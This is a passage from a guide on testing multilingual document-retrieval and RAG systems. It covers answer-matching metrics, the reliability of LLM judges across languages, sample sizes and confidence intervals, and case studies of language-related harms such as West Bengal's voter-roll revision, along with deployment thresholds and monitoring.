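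Clear instructions can greatly raise agreement between annotators. Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025), in *MEMERAG*, had native speakers of English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi judge whether the retrieved passages supported each sentence of an answer. In an English pilot, agreement measured by AC1 was 0.45, and it reached 0.81 after the researchers gave annotators a flow chart and a label for hard cases. In the final data, AC1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 by language, but each figure comes from only 13 to 31 sentences. A team should have two people label at least 50 items in every language, because agreement in English is weak evidence of agreement in Hindi.

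### Correct answers that matching rules reject

The simplest way to score an answer is to compare it with a reference answer. Exact match accepts only identical text. Edit distance gives partial credit, using the same formula used to score a parser. In the table below, the first four answers are correct and the last one is wrong.

| What differs | Reference | System's answer | Exact match | Edit-distance score |
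|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case form (Finnish, "in Helsinki") | Helsinki | Helsingissä | 0 | 0.64 |
| Script | Siemens | Сименс | 0 | 0 |
| Numerals | 1250 | ١٢٥٠ | 0 | 0 |
| Date format and calendar | 31 มีนาคม 2569 | 31/03/2026 | 0 | 0.29 |
| The year is wrong | 31/03/2026 | 31/03/2025 | 0 | 0.90 |

The Thai date is correct because the Thai calendar runs 543 years ahead. The wrong answer gets the highest score.

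Many document benchmarks use average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), the edit-distance score with anything below 0.5 set to zero. *InfographicVQA* (2021) justifies the cut-off on the grounds that a larger difference is unlikely to come from an OCR error. That is sensible for answers copied from an English page, but here it scores three correct answers as zero.

ANLS compares the system's answer with every accepted answer and keeps the best score, so a team can fix much of this by listing more accepted answers. The scoring script should convert all digits to one numeral system and all dates to one format and calendar. NFKC normalisation doesn't convert Arabic digits to Western ones, so the script needs a separate step for that. Speakers of each language should add the other spellings and scripts of each name.

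A score based on shared words gives zero for the Hebrew בית ("house") and בבית ("in the house"), because Hebrew writes "in the house" as a single word. For *HeQ*, a Hebrew question-answering benchmark, Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2025) designed a score that finds the most similar word in the answer for each word in the reference and averages the similarities, which gives these two words 0.75. Pairs of correct answers to the same question averaged 0.727 on this measure and 0.576 on shared words, while wrong answers averaged 0.093 and 0.019. The new score gives 0.5 to "1921" when the correct answer is "1948", so Cohen and colleagues use whole-word matching when more than half the characters are digits.

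Looser matching can also accept wrong answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, reduced words to their base forms before matching but rejected scoring by similarity of meaning. A croissant and a piece of cake are similar, but only one may be the right answer about a country's breakfast. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary benchmark, records exact matches, inflected forms and synonyms separately. Any team can do the same to let readers see how much of a score depends on lenient matching.

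### How reliable LLM judges are across languages

An LLM judge can recognise that 2569 and 2026 are the same year, so it suits answers that matching rules handle badly. Reliability varies with the language, the task and the judge model.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same answers in up to 25 languages. They treated the verdicts in each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters. The average was about 0.3, which they took as a sign that LLMs aren't yet reliable judges of multilingual answers. But every answer was a correct reference answer, so "correct" was always the right verdict, and the imbalance lowers kappa as it does in the second row of the agreement table. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts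 in pairs of languages agreed about 96% of the time on average.

A newer study, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), avoids this problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It compares GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text. The first three rows below come from multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, and the last comes from the *MEMERAG* data, where judges decided whether a passage supports a sentence. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

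| | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa across languages | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Same verdict as in English | 97.8% | 93.4% | 85.7% |
| Balanced accuracy, multiple choice | 96.1% | 89.6% | 82.9% |
| Balanced accuracy, passage support | 73.5% | 69.0% | 74.1% |

GPT-6.1 was nearly consistent across languages, but all three judges were much weaker on the task closest to RAG. In 2025, the best judge that Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested reached 72.6% on that task, so there has been little progress. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 with low reasoning effort and Qwen with reasoning turned off, so both may do better with more reasoning.

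In languages with little training data, Jev also wrongly accepted 8.25% of all answers after rejecting the same ones in English, compared with 1.88% in well-resourced languages. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. A system would therefore look better in Yoruba than it is if judged by Jev, and worse if judged by Qwen.

Such errors can hide a gap between languages or create one. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) checked the judge M-Prometheus-14B against human ratings in six languages. The judge agreed with people on 80.3% of answers, but on multiple-choice questions it marked 66.0% of answers correct, while people marked 37.9% correct. Its marks put accuracy on Hindi questions 3.8 points below English, but matching the chosen option gave a gap of 19.8 points. On a test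 with short written answers, the judge's pass rate matched people's when the model had to answer in English, but was 14 points too low when it had to answer in Hindi. That test had only about 50 answers in each language.

AI judges agree less with people in languages with less data. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge, with a human annotator on 1,238 answers, using four criteria. Agreement, measured with a kappa for graded scores, ranged from 0.10 to 0.83. On one criterion the person's average score was 0.054 and the judge's was 0.574, yet 87.5% of their scores were within one point of each other. For Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found that judges' scores correlated with native speakers' at 0.46 for grammar and at 0.16,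 which was not statistically significant, for whether the text was proper Bashkir.

Rewriting the prompt isn't a dependable remedy. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open models as judges in 27 languages on a five-point scale. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts. On multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between English and translated instructions for Jev. English instructions are therefore a reasonable default, but the team should test them with its own judge.

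Researchers often don't compare an LLM judge with people or reference labels where that check would matter most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that 23 had made this comparison in at least one language, which for some was English. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those judged answers in low-resource languages.

### Checking a judge against native speakers

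1. **Choose the answers before running the judge.** In each language, take answers from the systems under comparison. Include at least 100 that turn out to be right and 100 that turn out to be wrong.
2. **Have speakers mark them blind.** They should see the question, the evidence page and the answer, but not the judge's verdict or the system's name. Yeom and colleagues also locked the human ratings before comparing them with the judge's. At the 5.5 minutes per question that *MEMERAG*'s annotators needed, 200 answers take about 18 hours. Simple right-or-wrong marking should be faster.
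3. **Give 50 of the answers to a second speaker.** If two people agree on only 85%, nobody should expect the judge to reach 95%.
4. **Calculate two rates for each language**, the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Overall agreement mixes them together.
5. **Correct the scores, or replace the judge.** If the rates differ between languages, use the formula below. If the judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones, have people mark that language.
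6. **Repeat the check** after changing the judge model or its prompt.

The correction is

true accuracy = (pass rate − wrong answers accepted) / (right answers accepted − wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time in both English and Thai. The judge accepts 95% of right answers in both languages, but it accepts 10% of wrong answers in English and 30% in Thai. The system's pass rate is then 69.5% in English and 75.5% in Thai, so Thai looks better. For Thai, the formula gives (0.755 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.70. The judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are estimated from a sample, so the corrected score is less certain than the pass rate.

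Price doesn't justify using a weak judge on a benchmark of this size. Liu and colleagues paid about $5 with GPT-6.1 and 8 cents with Jev for every 1,000 *MEMERAG* judgements.

### How many questions a language needs

A score from a sample of questions has a margin of error. For a share such as top-k accuracy, the 95% interval is approximately

score ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. With 45 questions and 70% accuracy, this is 1.96 × √(0.21 / 45) = 0.134, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. With 200 questions and 80% accuracy the margin is 5.5 points.

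Comparing two languages takes more questions, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85%, a team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

questions in each language. The table below shows what smaller tests can do. The last column gives the lower score that a second language, tested with the same number of questions, must have for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time.

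| Questions per language | Margin at 80% accuracy | Detectable against 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11.7 points | 53% |
| 80 | 8.8 | 60% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 68% |
| 400 | 3.9 | 72% |
| 900 | 2.6 | 74.5% |

With 200 questions per language, the design in the previous section would detect a gap between 80% in English and 65% in Thai, but it would often miss a gap of five points. At that design's rate of 1.9 hours per question, 900 questions would take about 1,700 hours per language, so few organisations will be able to detect small gaps between languages.

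Comparing two systems takes fewer questions when both answer the same ones. If 9% of all questions are answered correctly only by system A and 4% only by system B, about 400 questions are enough to detect the five-point difference.

These figures assume the questions are independent. The system may get all four questions about the same badly scanned contract wrong, which makes the true margin wider. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over documents. A script draws documents at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set, then rescores the system on their questions. It does this about 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

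The cross-lingual test by Kolavi and Jain has 1,000 questions in 22 languages, or about 45 per language. It is scored with nDCG@5, which lies between 0 and 1, so the formula gives an upper limit on the margin of error. For NetraEmbed's score of 0.716, that limit is 0.03 over the whole set and 0.13 for one language. NetraEmbed's large overall lead is therefore reliable, but a ranking of the 22 languages would mostly reflect chance. There are 484 combinations of question and page language, so if each question has one evidence page, each combination has only about two questions. The separate single-language sets have about 200 questions each, which lowers the limit for one language to 0.06.

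*MORE* has at most ten pages per language. If a parser reads eight of ten pages acceptably, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 49% to 94%. This interval is more reliable than the simple formula for such a small sample. For an average of page scores, the margin depends on how much the pages differ, and would be about 11 points either side with a typical spread of 15 points between pages. *MORE* can therefore reveal a large failure in one language, but it can't separate two parsers that are five points apart there. Its averages over all 149 languages are much more precise.

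### Reporting the results

Suppose two systems have these invented scores:

| System | English | Turkish | Arabic | Hindi | Thai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 85 | 84 | 82 | 52 | 79 |
| B | 80 | 79 | 78 | 77 | 76 | 78 |

System A has the higher average but fails nearly half the time for Thai users. An average is also weighted towards the languages that supply most of the questions, a bias that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues note in leaderboards too.

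Reports should show the worst language's score, with its margin of error, next to the average. The lowest of many noisy scores is usually below the system's true accuracy in that language. If a system's true accuracy were 70% in all 22 languages and each had 45 questions, the lowest score would still be about 57% by chance. Before concluding that a language is the weakest, the team should test it again on new questions.

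For each language, a report should give:

- the number of questions and documents, and the score with its 95% interval, since a count of datasets such as the one behind the Evidence Strength Score doesn't reveal how precise a result is
- top-k accuracy and answer accuracy separately, with unanswerable questions in their own column
- which systems supplied the pool, and the share of each system's top ten pages that have a label
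- agreement between annotators, with the raw counts
- how the team scored answers and, if it used an LLM judge, the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted
- "not tested" for any language that users need and the benchmark leaves out, because a missing row is easy to overlook.

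## What unvalidated performance costs users, and how to decide on deployment

Many organisations launch a system without testing each language their users speak. Errors in one of them can then go unnoticed for months.

### How a language can fail without anyone noticing

Suppose 90% of a system's queries are in Spanish and 10% in Arabic, and it finds the right page as often as the visual retriever ColQwen2 did on VisR-Bench, 94.3% of the time in Spanish and 27.2% in Arabic. The overall figure is 0.9 × 94.3 + 0.1 × 27.2 = 87.6%. But out of 1,000 queries, 51 fail in Spanish and 73 in Arabic, so Arabic accounts for a tenth of the queries and almost 60% of the failures. If Arabic speakers stop using the system and their share of queries falls to 2%, the overall figure rises to 93.0%.

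Errors are hard to spot from the answers alone. A language model writes fluent Arabic whether or not the search found the right page, and the managers who bought the system often can't read Arabic. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes the same problem with translation software in an article on asylum cases. The software's fluent output can contain errors that people who don't know the language can't detect.

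Even an obvious fault can persist if nobody tests for it. For months, callers to Washington state's Department of Licensing who chose Spanish heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent, according to the Associated Press (2026). One test call would have revealed the problem. Maya Edwards came across it in the summer of 2025 and later posted a video that drew a million views. OPB's *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* (2026) reports that she was surprised "that nobody checked it".

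### Misread names in West Bengal

One of the best-documented harms from a document system comes from India. In late 2025 the Election Commission's Special Intensive Revision was checking voters in 12 states and territories against rolls about 20 years old. Voters who could link themselves or a relative to the old rolls were not supposed to need any documents.

In West Bengal, most of the 2002 records were in Bengali. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that software digitised the paper rolls, put the names into English and compared them with what voters had entered on their forms. In mid-December the software flagged 13.1 million people, or 17.1% of the state's voters.

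Voters who had made no mistakes could still be flagged because errors arose at several stages. eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to ‘Byneerjnzee’* describes a man who received a notice because the converted roll had garbled his father's surname. Conversion from the Bengali script also turned Xalxo, a surname common in the Oraon community, into "Khalkho". The matching step treated ordinary variants such as "Mohammed" and "Md" as discrepancies.

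Nobody had measured the accuracy of the digitised rolls. A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that it might be 95% in one state and 60% in another. Checking 400 randomly chosen names in each state against the paper rolls would have estimated it with a margin of error of about 2 points at 95% and 5 points at 60%. Even at 95%, with one name in 20 wrong, strict matching would have flagged nearly 4 million of West Bengal's roughly 77 million voters because of digitisation errors alone.

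No published count shows how many of the flagged cases came from language errors. Several of the rules were unrelated to language, such as one that flagged voters if more than six people had named the same ancestor. In *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), the Supreme Court put the "logical discrepancy" group at about 13.6 million and ordered officials to display the names and hear the people affected. A lawyer for the petitioners estimated that about 7 million cases were minor name or spelling mismatches (LiveLaw, *Mamata Banerjee To Argue Plea Against WB SIR*, 2026). The Commission's own IT officials traced some of the problems to its software and to unclear scans, according to *Bengal voter revision hit by software errors* (Yadav, 2026). One of the judges, Joymalya Bagchi, called the matching tools "very restrictive" and pointed out that Roy and Ray are forms of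 one surname (LiveLaw, *West Bengal SIR*, 2026).

The revision removed up to 9.1 million names before the state election in April 2026, according to International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy. Many belonged to people who had died or moved away. About 2.71 million people were removed after judicial officers and tribunals considered the discrepancies in their records, and the Supreme Court ruled that they could not vote while their appeals were pending. The authorities defended the revision as a routine measure with adequate safeguards, and the Court upheld it in late May.

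Because people reviewed those 2.71 million cases, it is impossible to tell how many of the exclusions resulted from a software error. The summonses, which required millions of voters to attend a hearing or send a representative, are easier to attribute to software errors. Election workers told the Collective that minor inconsistencies far outnumbered serious mismatches.

Human review was supposed to catch these. The Commission told the Court that local officers considered each case before signing a notice. Two officers told the Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Even if four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, they would have less than 30 seconds for each.

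### Translation, speech and summaries

Most of the other reported incidents involve translation. The Lowy Institute cites an Afghan woman whose asylum claim failed after software changed "I" to "we" in her testimony. In 2023, the news site Context reported one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. This is only one person's estimate, but few people were in a position to make one.

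Courts have ruled differently on searches where police used Google Translate to ask for consent. In 2018 a Kansas court threw out evidence from a car search because the officer had asked for consent this way, as Quartz reported. The app's Spanish translation, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer to "Can I look for the car?" In 2025 a US appeals court accepted consent that another officer had obtained with Google Translate, according to Casemine's *Digital Translation and Consent Searches*.

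The UK Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum interviews. Johari (2026) reports that the department's own evaluation found 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete. That figure covers all the summaries together, so it doesn't show the error rate for any one language. Johari also stresses that the tool doesn't show officials where a summary departs from the interview. An answer from a RAG system has the same weakness unless it shows the page it came from.

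None of these systems answered questions from a collection of documents, so they don't show that RAG systems have caused similar harm. The evidence on RAG shows only unequal accuracy, such as the gap Amiraz and colleagues found between answers drawn from English laws and from Arabic ones. It is unclear how often patients, customers or employees have acted on such wrong answers. Hospitals and companies rarely publish complaints, and a person who gets a wrong answer in Arabic may never learn that it was wrong.

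### What a claim to support 109 languages covers

Suppliers often advertise how many languages their systems support. According to *MORE*, PaddleOCR-VL supports 109 languages, DeepSeekOCR over 100 and HunyuanOCR over 130. The next table compares those claims with the parsers' scores, out of 100, for reading text on cropped pieces of pages. As before, "Sanskrit" includes Thai and Khmer, and "Other" includes Hebrew.

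| Parser | Languages claimed | Latin | Cyrillic | Arabic | Sanskrit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanOCR | Over 130 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 80.2 | 63.1 | 70.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 109 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 56.5 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeekOCR | Over 100 | 90.2 | 82.6 | 59.1 | 50.5 | 59.8 |

Of the 149 languages in *MORE*, 80 use the Latin alphabet. A developer can therefore reach a high language count with a system that reads one alphabet well, so the count is little evidence of how well the system reads Khmer or Hebrew.

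Until recently, outsiders had few ways to check such claims. *MORE* cites PaddleOCR-VL's strong results on OmniDocBench, which covers only English and Chinese. Other common tests cover about ten languages. The developers of dots.ocr built a test with 126 languages, but *MORE* lists it as not open, so other teams can't rerun it.

"Supported" may mean only that the training data included some text in the language. A buyer should ask the supplier for the product's score in each language the buyer needs, how many pages or questions the score is based on, who wrote the reference answers and which version of the product the score is for. If the supplier has no such figures for a language, the buyer should treat it as untested.

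### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping judges research the law and helping officials examine asylum applications. A tool that finds pages in staff manuals would usually fall outside that list.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires the training and testing data for a high-risk system to be relevant, to be sufficiently representative of the people the system will serve, and to take account of the geographical and functional setting where people will use it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Neither article mentions language, but a provider that sells an asylum tool for Arabic documents and has tested it only in English would struggle to show that its test data fits the setting.

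These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms.

US health care has a more specific rule. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text is complex or technical. In 2026 the health department gave notice that a court had struck down parts of the 2024 rule on discrimination in health care, but those parts concern gender identity, not translation (IFEBP, *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs*,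 2026).

It is less clear how the translation rule applies to RAG. If an insurer's assistant answers a Vietnamese question from an English policy, it has in effect translated part of the policy, but the rule refers to "machine translation" and doesn't mention generated answers. A careful insurer would treat these answers as machine translation.

Organisations outside these rules can put similar duties in the contract. They can specify a minimum score for each language on the buyer's own questions, a new test after every model change, and the right to switch off one language without penalty.

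### Setting a minimum score for each language

The minimum should depend on how much a wrong answer costs. Write b for the benefit of a correct answer, c for the cost of a wrong answer that the user believes, and p for the share of answers that are correct. The system does more good than harm when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which gives

minimum accuracy = c / (b + c)

Suppose a correct answer about holiday rules saves an employee 10 minutes, and a wrong one takes 40 minutes to sort out. The system must then be right at least 40 / (10 + 40) = 80% of the time to avoid a net loss. A wrong deadline for an asylum appeal could do a hundred times as much harm as a correct one does good, which would raise the minimum to about 99%. A test of 200 questions can't establish that level of accuracy, because even a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. For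 such questions, a person has to check every answer, whatever the test score.

The minimum can also differ between languages. A Thai employee who can't read the English manual behind an answer is less likely to catch a mistake than a colleague who can, so both c and the minimum are higher for Thai users.

Teams should compare the lower end of the score's 95% interval with the minimum, because the score itself may be high by chance. The next table applies an 80% minimum to system A, the invented example from the previous section. It assumes 200 questions in each language and that each score is the share of correct answers.

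| Language | Score | Lower end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 88% | Launch |
| Turkish | 85% | 80% | Launch |
| Arabic | 84% | 79% | Test more questions |
| Hindi | 82% | 77% | Launch with a fallback |
| Thai | 52% | 45% | Don't launch written answers |

If Arabic stays at 84%, about 125 more questions will bring the lower end up to 80%. Hindi would need about 1,400 questions in total, so improving the system or adding a fallback makes more sense than further testing. For questions where a mistake would do little harm, a team could reasonably use the score itself instead of the lower end and launch in all four of the better languages.

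### Fallbacks for a language that misses the minimum

| Fallback | When it suits | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question, search, and translate the answer back | The system works well in another language that covers the same documents | Accuracy of the whole chain, especially names, dates and negations |
| Show the pages without a written answer | Users can read the documents | Top-k accuracy |
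| Refuse to answer when the evidence is weak | The system can tell its good answers from its bad ones | Accuracy of the answers it gives, and how many questions it refuses |
| Have a person review each answer | Few queries, serious consequences | Staff hours at the expected volume |
| Don't launch, and refer users to a person | Nothing else reaches the minimum | That the person exists and speaks the language |

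A system that performs poorly in one language can still be usable there if it refuses mostly the questions it would get wrong. System A gives 104 correct and 96 wrong answers to 200 Thai questions. Suppose a stricter setting makes it answer only 100 of them, 90 correctly. It loses 14 correct answers but avoids 86 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answers is 90%, above the 80% minimum. The team has to choose the setting using Thai questions, not English ones, and check it on a separate set of Thai questions.

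Organisations should calculate the human review workload before launch. If 100 Arabic answers a day take ten minutes each to check, that is about 17 hours of work a day, or more than two full-time reviewers. If the organisation can't pay for them, the system should answer fewer kinds of question. Reviewers given more answers than they can check will end up approving everything, as the officers in West Bengal largely did.

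### When poor support is better than none

A strict performance minimum can leave people without service in their language. The Washington agency removed the foreign-language options from its phone system after the fault in its Spanish option became known, according to StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system*. Spanish speakers lost little, since the option had been giving them English. But if any of the other languages worked, their speakers lost a useful service because of a fault in the Spanish option.

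Search without written answers is often the best compromise. Users who can read the documents see immediately when a page is irrelevant, so a failed search might waste one minute while a successful one saves ten. The formula then gives a minimum success rate of 1 / 11, or 9%. The practical minimum is higher because people would abandon a search that failed nine times out of ten, but one that finds the right page 60% of the time is worth having if the alternative is reading 40 contracts.

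The argument is weaker for written answers, because people who have no other source of help are also the least able to check them. An imperfect system may also replace something better, as when an office launches a Dari assistant and stops paying for Dari interpreters. The Lowy Institute observes that governments with large backlogs increasingly put speed ahead of individual analysis.

An organisation should therefore launch in a language that falls below its usual minimum only if mistakes are easy to correct, users can see the source in a language they read, and the existing human service stays open. Decisions about a person's vote, asylum claim or medical treatment don't qualify, because mistakes in them are not easy to correct. The organisation should also set a date by which the language must reach the usual minimum or be withdrawn.

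### Telling users and monitoring the system

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is of little use because it applies equally to languages the system handles well and those it handles badly. A better notice for the Hindi version would warn that about one answer in five was wrong in testing, link to the source page and give a phone number for someone who speaks Hindi. If the answer comes from a document in another language, the notice should mention that too. A native speaker should read the notice in the live system, along with a few of the answers.

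After launch, the team should:

1. **Record the language of every query** and report failures by language. A falling number of Arabic queries is a warning, as is a rise in users who ask in Arabic and then repeat the question in English.
2. **Have a speaker mark 50 random answers in each language every month.** The margin of error is about 10 points at 85% accuracy, so small changes won't show, but a fall to 60% will.
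3. **Rerun the test questions** after any change to the parser, index, embedding model, answering model or prompt.
4. **Give users a way to report errors in their own language**, and make sure that somebody who reads it deals with the reports.
5. **Name a person who can switch off one language**, and agree beforehand on the score that will trigger it.

Warnings may change nothing without the last step. *India’s SIR Voter Purge Shows Digital Authoritarianism in Action* (Gupta, 2026) cites an *Indian Express* report that two of the Election Commission's three members objected on the record at least 14 times in ten months to how the revision and its database were being run. The revision continued, and its latest phase covered 16 states and three union territories.
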